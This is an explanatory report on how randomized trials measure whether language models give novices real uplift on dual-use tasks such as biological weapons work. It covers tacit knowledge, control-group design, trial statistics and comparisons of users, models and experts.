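Individual failures are hard to interpret too. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to the first one's documents and its first two tests still failed, but its staff had deliberately chosen a different design. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed but had still not built a weapon by 1991, partly because it was short of skilled people and partly because an Israeli air raid had disabled its reactor in 1981.

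The main historical argument about biological weapons comes from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), which concludes that biological weapons programs rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. According to *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015), the book draws on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs and on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult.

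Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most telling case is a Soviet weapon designed in Russia and assigned to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff received extensive written procedures and samples but took five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions took three years of further experiments, and the result differed slightly from the original.

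This case is better evidence about what documents can convey than the nuclear cases are, because the plant already had the instructions and the material, and the visitors supplied what was missing. But it is one case, and factory production is very different from what a novice might attempt in a small laboratory.

Kathleen Vogel is more cautious about using the concept. In *Bioweapons proliferation*, a study of the Soviet program and of scientists from a Kazakh facility, she argues that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are insufficient for assessing the threat. Marris and colleagues cite Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley as showing that organization matters as well as skill, since each stage of a weapons program needs different teams that cooperate. If so, a program can fail even when all its scientists are competent.

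Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. That seems to fit the nuclear record best, since most of the countries that tried to build nuclear weapons eventually succeeded.

None of these programs had an interactive adviser. When a batch failed and the written procedure didn't explain why, the staff in Kazakhstan had to experiment or wait for someone who knew. A language model can answer follow-up questions but has no hands-on experience in the plant, so it may be more useful than the documents and less useful than experienced colleagues. The historical cases compare documents with colleagues, so we can't tell from them how close a model comes to either.

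### The reply that much of it can be put into words

In the RAND report *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break technical work into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and say that a model can describe these in words. Their definition of tacit knowledge implies that it stops being tacit once someone has expressed it, as the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains.

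Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that analysts treat tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that experts could easily write down, and leave out bodily and communal knowledge. Brent and McKelvey could reply that what matters is whether a person can complete the task, not what the knowledge is called. But if a task needs bodily knowledge, a person may not be able to complete it even with an accurate description.

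Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, learned from the internet and worked through unexpected problems. They judge that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory biology they worry about.

The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work without a mentor. It can't show how often this happens, because Brent and McKelvey chose it knowing he had succeeded, and people who tried and gave up leave few records. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. Marris and colleagues cite a study of Aum Shinrikyo which suggested that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones.

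Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a piece of virology work and judged their guidance accurate. In another RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that an LLM can write relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, though they wanted a more rigorous check of their automated grader. Both results concern what models can put into words. Experiments such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are needed to test whether a novice can act on those words.

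The two sides also have different tasks in mind. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so the hardest skills on their scale may not matter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that such assessments look only at the first stage of making a weapon, and that each later stage needs its own expertise. Both could be right, Jia and colleagues about a small, crude attempt and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a working weapon. A claim about whether tacit knowledge is a barrier therefore needs to specify which outcome it would prevent.

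### Bread, step by step

The help a beginner can get with a task depends greatly on the kind of adviser. Suppose a beginner wants to bake a plain loaf at home and later takes a job in a bakery. The table shows what each kind of adviser could provide in principle, if its advice is correct.

| Step | Knowledge needed | Text adviser | Adviser that sees images | Recorded video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
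| Choose a recipe and weigh the ingredients | Written down | Nearly everything | Little more | Little more |
| Adjust the water to suit the flour | Weak, partly somatic | Signs to look for | An opinion on how the dough looks, but not on how it feels | An example of good dough |
| Knead | Somatic | A description of the movement | Comments on technique | A demonstration to copy |
| Decide whether the dough has risen enough | Weak | A simple test | A comparison of photos taken before and after | An example of risen dough |
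| Get good results from this particular oven | Weak, plus facts about the oven | A plan for a trial loaf | An opinion on the crust | Little, because the oven differs |
| Work out why a loaf is dense | Weak | Questions and likely causes | A look at the inside of the loaf | Common causes only |
| Run the bakery's morning shift | Communal | A draft schedule | Possibly some causes of delay | Another crew's routine |

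A text adviser is most useful for weak tacit knowledge, because it can put that knowledge into words when the baker asks. But the baker has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. If the adviser accepts images, a photo can replace much of the description, though the baker still has to know when to take one. A video can show a movement better than words can, but it can't answer questions or identify the baker's mistakes. The baker still has to practice, whichever of these sources they use.

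Sometimes an expert can turn a judgment made by feel into a rule that a beginner can follow. A baker may judge by touch that dough is ready, while a beginner can press a finger into it and see whether the dent fills in slowly. The more such rules experts or models can find, the stronger Brent and McKelvey's case becomes. Looking for these rules is also a good way to test whether a step needs hands-on practice.

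A model with access to a camera may still misunderstand what is in front of it and give bad advice. While Romero-Severson and colleagues were developing their small laboratory trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio. According to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), it repeatedly told novices to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. This confused the novices, who also found the interface distracting. The problem eased when the researchers switched to another model and setup, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

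Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. How much this matters depends partly on how soon a mistake shows. A baker who follows bad advice wastes some flour and an afternoon, but can see and taste the result. Olvera describes how someone in an improvised laboratory might watch cultures fail for weeks without understanding why. A breakdown of the task should therefore record how quickly and clearly a failure at each step would show.

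The breakdown can also help explain a measured uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has five steps, that all of them must succeed, and that success at one doesn't affect the chances at another. A novice has an 80% chance at each of four steps that depend on written knowledge and a 20% chance at a fifth that depends on practiced hands. The chance of finishing is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08

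or about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each written step to 95% but doesn't help with the fifth, the chance of finishing rises to about 16%. That is an uplift ratio of 2, yet five in six novices still fail. If practice without the model raised the chance at the fifth step to 80%, about 33% would finish, and with both the practice and the model about 65% would. A study that recorded only how many people finished would find that the model had doubled the success rate, but not that most of the remaining failures came from a step it hadn't helped with.

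## Designing a fair comparison

Breaking a task into steps shows where a model might help, but researchers need a comparison to find out whether it does. Suppose 200 beginners each try to bake a loaf that meets a fixed standard, and 100 of them, chosen at random, may use a model. Thirty people in that group succeed, compared with ten in the control group. The meaning of this gap depends on choices the researchers made beforehand, such as whom they recruited and what the control group could use.

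*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the team's interview study with 16 practitioners. It sorts the problems the practitioners raised into nine groups and rates how far each stems from LLMs themselves. Some problems, such as recruiting suitable people, arise in any trial. Only the problem that a model can change partway through a study without the researchers knowing gets the highest rating. The ratings are the interviewers' own judgment. Only one of the practitioners worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

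### Being offered the model, using it, or using it well

The gap between 30 and 10 successes is the effect of being offered the model, counting participants who never opened it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main result. It compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. It also suits decisions about release, because a company can offer people a model but can't make them use it.

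If some participants ignored the model, the effect of using it is larger:

effect of use = effect of the offer / (share of the model group who used it − share of the control group who used it)

If 80 of the 100 used the model and nobody in the control group did, the effect of use is 20 / 0.8 = 25 percentage points. This assumes that the offer made no difference to the 20 who ignored it. Comparing only the 80 users with the control group would undo the random assignment, because those 80 chose to use the model.

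The choice of whom to count can change whether a study's main result is significant. When Hong and colleagues counted everyone they had randomized in their laboratory trial, 69% of the model group and 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large in the model's favor if the model made no difference, was 0.059. Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rules, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, and the p-value was 0.025. Many fields call a result significant below 0.05, and only the second comparison met that threshold. The second comparison doesn't measure the effect of using the model either, since participants had to open it only once to qualify.

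The effect of using a model well is harder to estimate. One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, pointed out that such trials measure a model's capability combined with participants' ability to use it. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomize training as well as access, perhaps by giving one group the model and another the model plus several weeks of practice.

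People also change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects at any given point in a trial:

- The global effect compares people who have had help all along with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people getting help for the first time with people who have never had it.
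- The habituation effect compares people who have had help all along with people getting it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it.

It follows from these definitions that

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose a model adds 30 points on the first day, when users check all its answers, but only 20 points a month later because they have stopped checking. The habituation effect is −10 points. A trial that reported only the 20 points would hide a problem that a better interface might fix. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic help, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose giving some people help throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it at staggered times for the rest. They designed this for tools that recommend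 a single decision, but expect the same concepts to apply to LLMs, which often do more.

### Who counts as a novice

Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in any of three kinds of laboratory work. A third-year biology student who had only attended lectures could qualify. Half the participants came from biological fields, 32% from other sciences and engineering, and 18% from the humanities and elsewhere.

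Counting students of the field as novices could bias the result in either direction. They may know enough to succeed without the model, which raises the control group's score and leaves less room for uplift. Or they may ask the model better questions and notice more of its mistakes, which makes the uplift larger than other beginners would get. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed the model's effect on growing cells. But according to the 2026 guidelines, testing for a difference between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the main effect, so this is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. For concerns about people with no scientific training, the most relevant participants are the 18%, or about 28 people across both groups.

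Gupta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by limiting participants' education, but the limits differed by subject area. Participants planning a radiological scenario needed at least one college-level course on a topic related to radiation, while those planning a nuclear one needed no relevant course and could have taken at most two. Differences in results between subject areas could therefore be partly due to differences between the participants.

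A biology novice may be experienced with AI. Some participants Zhang and colleagues recruited had evaluated language models or practiced writing prompts before, so they might get more from a model than most novices.

The 2026 guidelines recommend measuring both subject knowledge and experience with AI before randomization. In trials with fewer than 500 people, researchers should then randomize separately within groups of similar participants. Hong and colleagues randomized separately only for the morning and afternoon sessions, for logistical reasons. They collected their baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had worked with or without the models for several days. Participants' answers about their own skills could therefore reflect that experience.

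Researchers cannot always recruit the people they want to study. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Nobody can recruit a sample of real attackers, so misuse studies rely on students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers.

### What the control group may use

People using a model can most easily outperform a control group that has no help. Such a control group may suit a closed-book exam, but most studies allow the internet. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to decide whether to block the summaries. If they don't, the study measures what a stronger model adds to the AI that people already use.

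The right control group depends on the decision the study will inform. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what the model would add to existing tools, including older models, so its control group should use those tools. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do needs a control group without AI. Comparing new models only with existing tools can hide a gradual increase, which one practitioner called the "boiling frog" problem. If each year's model raised novices' success rate by five percentage points over the previous year's, no single study would look alarming, but the rate would rise by 20 points in four years. If researchers have the resources, including both control groups would answer both questions.

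Keeping a control group free of AI takes work. Hong and colleagues gave participants Chromebooks and blocked language models, AI search summaries, email and messaging. Participants could read online forums but not post on them. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and could track model use only on their own platform. They argued that most of the people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers.

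That argument is reasonable, but rewards involve a trade-off. They make participants try as hard as someone with a real goal would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. One practitioner contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Some practitioners suggested offering an amnesty at the end, so that participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

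An AI-free control can also fail because people refuse to be in it. METR (2026) described this problem in its research on experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR began a second study that August, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they were holding back some tasks. "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," said one, referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand. Another participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

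These gaps probably leave out the cases where AI helps most. In the second study, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who had returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

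METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone fixed tasks so that they cannot withhold any. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Participants would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the study would have less statistical power.

### What the other group gets

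A study of one model can show clearly what that model adds, which is what its developer usually needs to know. But people who want help can use several models. Zhang and colleagues let participants switch between models from different companies and check one against another, and Hong and colleagues did much the same. This approach seems to give a better estimate of what a determined person could achieve, but it makes it harder to tell which model was responsible for the results.

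Researchers who study misuse must also decide whether to leave safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on estimates what the public can get from the product, while a trial with them off estimates what people could get if the safeguards failed. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that companies use to detect dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and about 90% of their participants still reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Because the two trials also differ in many other ways, we can't tell from their results how much safeguards reduce uplift.

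If only the group using AI gets training, the training itself may improve that group's results and make the comparison unfair. Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four-hour course on using LLMs before randomizing them, so the groups differed only in access to LLMs. Under the 2026 guidelines, both groups should also use the same screen layout, with the AI features disabled for the control group.

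New models are likely to appear during any long trial. According to the organizer's post for METR, companies launched four frontier models during Hong and colleagues' trial. The researchers added two new models, the second four days before the trial ended. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through theirs, but only 11% of participants used it, and adding it had no significant effect on the results. Keeping the same models throughout gives a cleaner estimate, but they may be out of date by the time the study is published. Adding new ones is more realistic, though the result then describes a changing set of tools.

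If researchers add a model during a study, they can limit the damage to the comparison by giving it to the whole group on the same day and recording the date. Unannounced changes to a model are worse. One practitioner in the interviews noticed that what was supposedly the same model had started refusing many more requests. Some practitioners therefore want developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

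The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year, or even one continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would add relatively little.

### What counts as doing better

Final success is usually the outcome people care about, but it provides little information when hardly anyone finishes. Only nine of the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the three tasks that made up its main outcome. The researchers therefore also measured partial progress by dividing the work into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. However, the steps are not independent, because someone who fails early cannot complete the later ones. A group that gets a better start can stay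 ahead at nearly every later step without further help.

Measuring speed can show gains among people who would have succeeded anyway, but speed is hard to measure. Some of METR's programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long the first task had taken. Faster work may also be worse. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomized study in which five people tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 papers. With an AI agent, they finished sooner and recovered better from obstacles, but the researchers had no independently verified results to check the work against.

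Human graders usually judge quality, and they may be more generous to the group they expect to do well. Gupta and colleagues' expert graders didn't know which plans came from people with the model. To hide which group each sample came from, Hong and colleagues gave participants invented names such as "Wise Wolf", and two couriers with no role in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the groups together. Participants always know whether they have a model, because no trial has a convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those without a model may give up or work harder to prove a point.

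A score can rise without any increase in skill. Zhang and colleagues discovered that some participants had found questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. A model can also change what a test measures. A programming test normally draws on knowledge of the language, logic and the ability to find bugs. When people use a model, the test may measure only whether they can finish the task.

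Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the study. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what people can achieve with the model, whether or not they learn anything, while a teacher wants to know what students can do alone. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a trial designed to answer the teacher's question. University students took a course in Python or game theory, and two-thirds of them had GPT while they studied, did assignments and reviewed. None of the students had it in the exam.

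Researchers then have to express the gap as a number. The baking trial gives three:

difference in success rates = 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points

risk ratio = 30% / 10% = 3.0

odds ratio = (30/70) / (10/90) ≈ 3.9

The difference shows how many more people succeed, here one for every five offered the model. The risk ratio shows that people offered the model are three times as likely to succeed. The odds ratio is again larger than the risk ratio. Researchers use it partly because a common statistical method for adjusting for participants' backgrounds produces it. It also treats success and failure symmetrically. If the researchers count bad loaves instead, 70 against 90, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, 1/3.9, or about 0.26. The risk ratio becomes 0.78, which makes the same result look much less impressive. It is best to report both success rates, so that readers can work out the other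 figures.

### The same people or different people

A study can have each participant work both with and without the model, or under only one condition. Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Their ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between conditions from task to task, while the 47 with technical backgrounds each worked under one. Alternating requires fewer people because each participant's ability affects both scores. But what participants learn from the model in one task may help them in a later task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. They may also come to rely on the model so much that they do worse without it, which would make the uplift look larger.

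Gupta and colleagues combined the two approaches to measure help with creating a plan separately from help with revising one. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Two other groups took part only on the first day, one planning without the model and the other with it. Comparing the first-day plans shows whether the model helped people create a plan. The evidence on revision is weaker because it compares the same people's plans before and after revision, and a second day of work might have improved them anyway. A fourth group that revised without the model would have shown how much they improved from the extra day alone.

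Sometimes researchers should randomize whole groups, because classmates and colleagues share what they learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomly assigned entire courses to have AI activities or not, and courses that took part for a second term switched conditions. The researchers said they did this for ethical and educational reasons, since every student in a course had the same access. Assigning whole courses also makes AI-generated help less likely to reach the control group. However, it makes the results less precise. Students in one course resemble one another and share a teacher, so 1,000 students in 50 courses provide less information than 1,000 unrelated students would.

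### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* organizes choices like these under five principles. It takes four from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell and adapts the fifth from guidelines on open science.

- Construct validity is about whether the score measures what the researchers say it does. The weight of a loaf would be a poor measure of baking skill.
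- Internal validity is about whether access to the model caused the difference, and not, say, a better oven.
- External validity is about which other people, tasks and models the result applies to.
- Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the numbers are strong enough to support the claim.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification are about whether other people can see what the researchers did, check it and get the same result.

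Doing well on one principle can't make up for failing another. A well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives, in the guidelines' words, "a credible answer to the wrong question". The fifth principle is especially hard to satisfy in misuse research. One practitioner complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week to complete a task. Some details are too sensitive to publish, but the length of a task rarely would be. Paskov and colleagues suggest sharing the sensitive details in fuller reports for a restricted set of readers.

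The 33 guidelines turn these principles into instructions. Researchers should register their plan before they start, name a single main outcome and report every effect with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. They should also be able to state their result in one sentence that names the people, the task, the comparison and the period. For the baking trial, that sentence might read: "Among beginners baking one loaf in one afternoon, being offered the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 31) compared with the internet alone."

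The strictest guideline sets the threshold for a new causal claim at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents and researchers in a young field can analyze their data in many ways until they find an effect. The baking result would easily meet this threshold. With only 20 people in each group, though, the same percentages would mean six successes against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues' cell-growing result would miss the threshold even with the more favorable p-value of 0.025.

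A stricter p-value threshold reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, unless researchers recruit about 70% more people. In misuse research, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. The guidelines reduce this problem by treating p-values as a scale of evidence, so a p-value of 0.025 might count as suggestive. That seems sensible, as long as nobody concludes that there was no uplift just because the p-value wasn't below 0.005. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

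Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this approach. After trying their own laboratory protocol on volunteers, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. They prefer to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because they don't think regulators currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description is valuable, and the guidelines also call for interviews and chat logs. But several developers have tied safety measures to whether a model gives novices significant help, and description alone can't show whether a gap between two groups is more than chance.

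The guidelines also catalog ways in which a trial can mislead. The table covers some of these faults and others from the trials above.

| Fault | Sign | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The control group uses AI | Logs or exit surveys show AI use, or the control group does unexpectedly well | Too small |
| People avoid the no-AI condition | Refusals to join, withheld tasks, unfinished no-AI tasks | Too small, if AI would have helped most there |
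| Participants share what they learn | Similar answers within a class or team, including from people without the model | Too small |
| More people drop out of one group | Unequal numbers at the end, or leavers with different early scores | Either direction |
| The model changes during the study | Refusals or results shift after a certain date | Mixes the effects of different models |
| One group gets more than the model | Extra training, more time or a better interface | Usually too large |
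| Earlier help affects later work | Unaided results depend on whether help came before or after | Either direction |
| The score misses the skill | The gain disappears in an unaided test or under another measure | Too large, if the claim is about skill |
| The task is too easy or too hard | Nearly everyone succeeds, or nearly everyone fails | Too small |
| Graders know who had the model | The paper doesn't mention blinding, or scores change when new graders mark the work | Usually too large |
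| Researchers choose the outcome afterward | The main outcome differs from the registered one | Usually too large |
| The study has too few people | The confidence interval includes both no effect and a large one | Either direction |

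## Comparing the user, the model, the pair and the expert

A trial with two groups gives one score for people working alone and another for people working with a model. The gap between them is the uplift, but it doesn't show how good the model was by itself, or how close its users came to an expert. Finding that out takes four scores on the same task:

- U, the user alone: what the control group achieves, usually with the internet
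- M, the model alone: what the model achieves with no human user
- A, the assisted user: what people achieve with the model
- E, the expert: what trained people achieve, usually without a model

Suppose novices score 20% alone and 50% with a model. If the model scores 80% by itself, the novices would have scored 30 points higher by copying its answers. If it scores only 35%, they must have contributed something, because neither they nor the model could reach 50% separately. How good 50% is depends on how well experts do. If experts score 45%, novices with the model have reached expert level on this test, but if experts score 90%, they are still far below it.

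Three measures follow from these scores:

uplift = A − U

gain over the better partner = A − max(U, M)

share of the model's advantage that reaches the user = (A − U) / (M − U)

Here max(U, M) is the larger of U and M. With the 80% model, the uplift is 30 points, the gain over the better partner is −30 points and the share is 30/60, or 50%. With the 35% model, the uplift is still 30 points, but the gain over the better partner is 15 points and the share is 200%. None of the studies below reports the share, which is calculated here to make their results easier to compare. It makes sense only when the model clearly does better than people working alone.

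M can be the average model's score or the best model's. A person who picks a model without knowing which is best should expect roughly the average score, while someone who knows can expect the best. M also depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, follow-up questions, files and tools to get the best work out of a model. If researchers ask the model each question once but give participants an hour with it, the pair may beat the model alone only because the researchers didn't get much out of the model.

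Benchmarks usually report M alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field focuses too much on what AI can do on its own. Uplift trials often report U and A but not M.

### A biology trial with all four scores

Zhang and colleagues' trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, is unusual in comparing all four. It gave 57 novices problems from eight task sets and allowed between 1.5 and 13 hours for each. Ten of the novices answered written questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had programming experience, usually did one long computer-based task each from the remaining two sets. Most of the trial's comparisons therefore rest on ten people, although they worked through 206 different questions.

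Participants with access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers put most of the questions directly to models, once each and without examples. For some question sets, they also had scores from experts, who could consult anything except an LLM or a colleague.

One set had 40 questions on practical problems in working with human pathogens. Each question listed several statements and asked for all the true ones. The scores were:

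- U = 0.104
- A = 0.413
- M = 0.411, the average across models
- E = 0.310

The three measures are then:

uplift = 0.413 − 0.104 = 0.309

gain over the better partner = 0.413 − 0.411 = 0.002

share reaching the user = 0.309 / 0.307 ≈ 101%

With a model, the novices scored almost the same as the average model and better than the experts. The simplest explanation is that they passed on the models' answers. But they could also have got these scores by changing some answers for the better and others for the worse. In an invented example, a model gets 41 of 100 questions right, and its users replace ten of its right answers with wrong ones but correct ten of its mistakes. They would also score 41. Researchers would have to compare the users' answers with the model's, question by question, to tell the two cases apart.

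The participants' notes suggest that, across the whole trial, about 81% of those with models asked for direct answers and about 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Much of the checking may therefore have replaced right answers with wrong ones, but the participants who deferred more could also have differed in other ways.

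The 101% also depends on using the average model as the comparison. If the best model had scored 0.55 (an invented figure), users would have gained only 69% of its advantage. Users could choose from several models, so the best one is arguably the fairer comparison.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so the experts might have scored higher with equal time. Assisted novices also scored higher than experts on a virology troubleshooting test (0.277 to 0.222). The control group scored only 0.051 on that test, which may be little better than guessing. A question with four statements has 15 possible answers if at least one statement is true, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time, and less often on questions with more statements.

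### Where users fell short of the model, and where they passed it

The table compares assisted novices with models on four of the tests. LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Humanity's Last Exam contains advanced questions from many fields. For the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, M appears to be the best model's score.

| Test | Assisted novices (A) | Model alone (M) | A − M | Share reaching the user |
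|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | 0.002 | 101% |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best) | −0.183 | At most 70% |
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 (best) | −0.239 | At most 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best) | 0.067 | Over 100%, if the model beat the control group |

The two upper limits come from assuming that the control group scored zero, which makes the share A/M. Any higher control score would make the share smaller.

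On the molecular biology test, users gained at most half of the best model's advantage. Experts also scored higher than the users, at 0.325. Some of the gap between the users and the best model may exist because participants chose weaker models. Scale AI, whose researchers led the trial with SecureBio, reports that the best model alone often did better than novices using models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, assisted novices scored 0.278, above the best model's 0.211 and far above the average model's 0.107. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured, open-ended questions. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 18 questions, so 0.278 would be five right answers and 0.211 about four. The researchers also stopped this test early because participants had found its questions online. And the paper describes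 the test's format as single-choice in one place and short-answer in another, so it isn't clear how open-ended the questions were.

The models made no measurable difference on the longest task, a virology design problem with six parts. The control group averaged 0.582 and the assisted group 0.534, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups had the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left less for the models to add. One control participant wrote that an LLM seemed less necessary here than on tasks with more information to find. The models may also have distracted participants, since the control group did better on three of the six parts and the assisted group on only one.

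Comparing people with models on this task is even harder. The models had to find the literature themselves, and two of the four refused most or all of the requests. The researchers scored each refusal as zero. The instructions for human participants also left out a required section on which the models were graded. With these caveats, the average model scored below both groups, so the share formula would divide one negative number by another and give a positive percentage, although the model had no advantage to pass on.

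The trial's best-known result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. Reading 4.16 as a ratio of success rates would put the rise at 5% to about 21%. The odds ratio's confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to a rise from 5% to somewhere between 12% and 27%.

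The average covers very different tasks. On one programming task, participants with models scored 0.778 and those without scored 0.167. On another, everyone scored zero, so the task was too hard to show whether the models helped. Participants with models improved on most tests as they kept working, while the control group's scores barely changed. Both groups were overconfident. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group.

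Some participants may not have been complete beginners, since one control participant who worked on LAB-Bench mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. The trial also took place entirely on computers. When Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory, they found no significant difference in how many completed the main set of tasks with and without LLMs.

### When the model's knowledge doesn't reach the user

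A medical trial by Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, shows how little of a model's ability may reach its users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the trial had 1,298 participants from the general public. LLMs working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

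The 94.9% is an average across three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), participants with a model did no better than a control group without AI, so the uplift was zero or negative. The pairs scored more than 60 percentage points below the models alone.

Part of that gap arises because each model tested alone received a complete, well-organized case, while the participants had to describe the problem themselves. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls this difference the "preformulation gap".

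This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' participants got so much more from their models. They had a precise written question they could paste in, and on most tests they had at least 90 minutes. But the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure. For example, the medical trial used older models.

A better model could close some of the gap by asking for details that users leave out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models already had the knowledge to ask, but that their training rewarded them for building on what users told them, not for noticing what was missing. If so, training the model to take a medical history would help patients more than raising M further. A trial that reports only U and A would miss this, because it would show that there was no uplift but not that the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

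### How often pairs beat the better partner

Researchers compared people, AI and human-AI pairs well before chatbots became common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems did non-generative tasks such as classifying images. In over 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

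The three researchers call a positive A − U "human augmentation" and a positive A − max(U, M) "human-AI synergy". To combine results in different units, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of people's scores and corrected for small samples. The result, Hedges' g, is 1 when two averages are one standard deviation apart.

On average, pairs did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 74% of unassisted people. But pairs did worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

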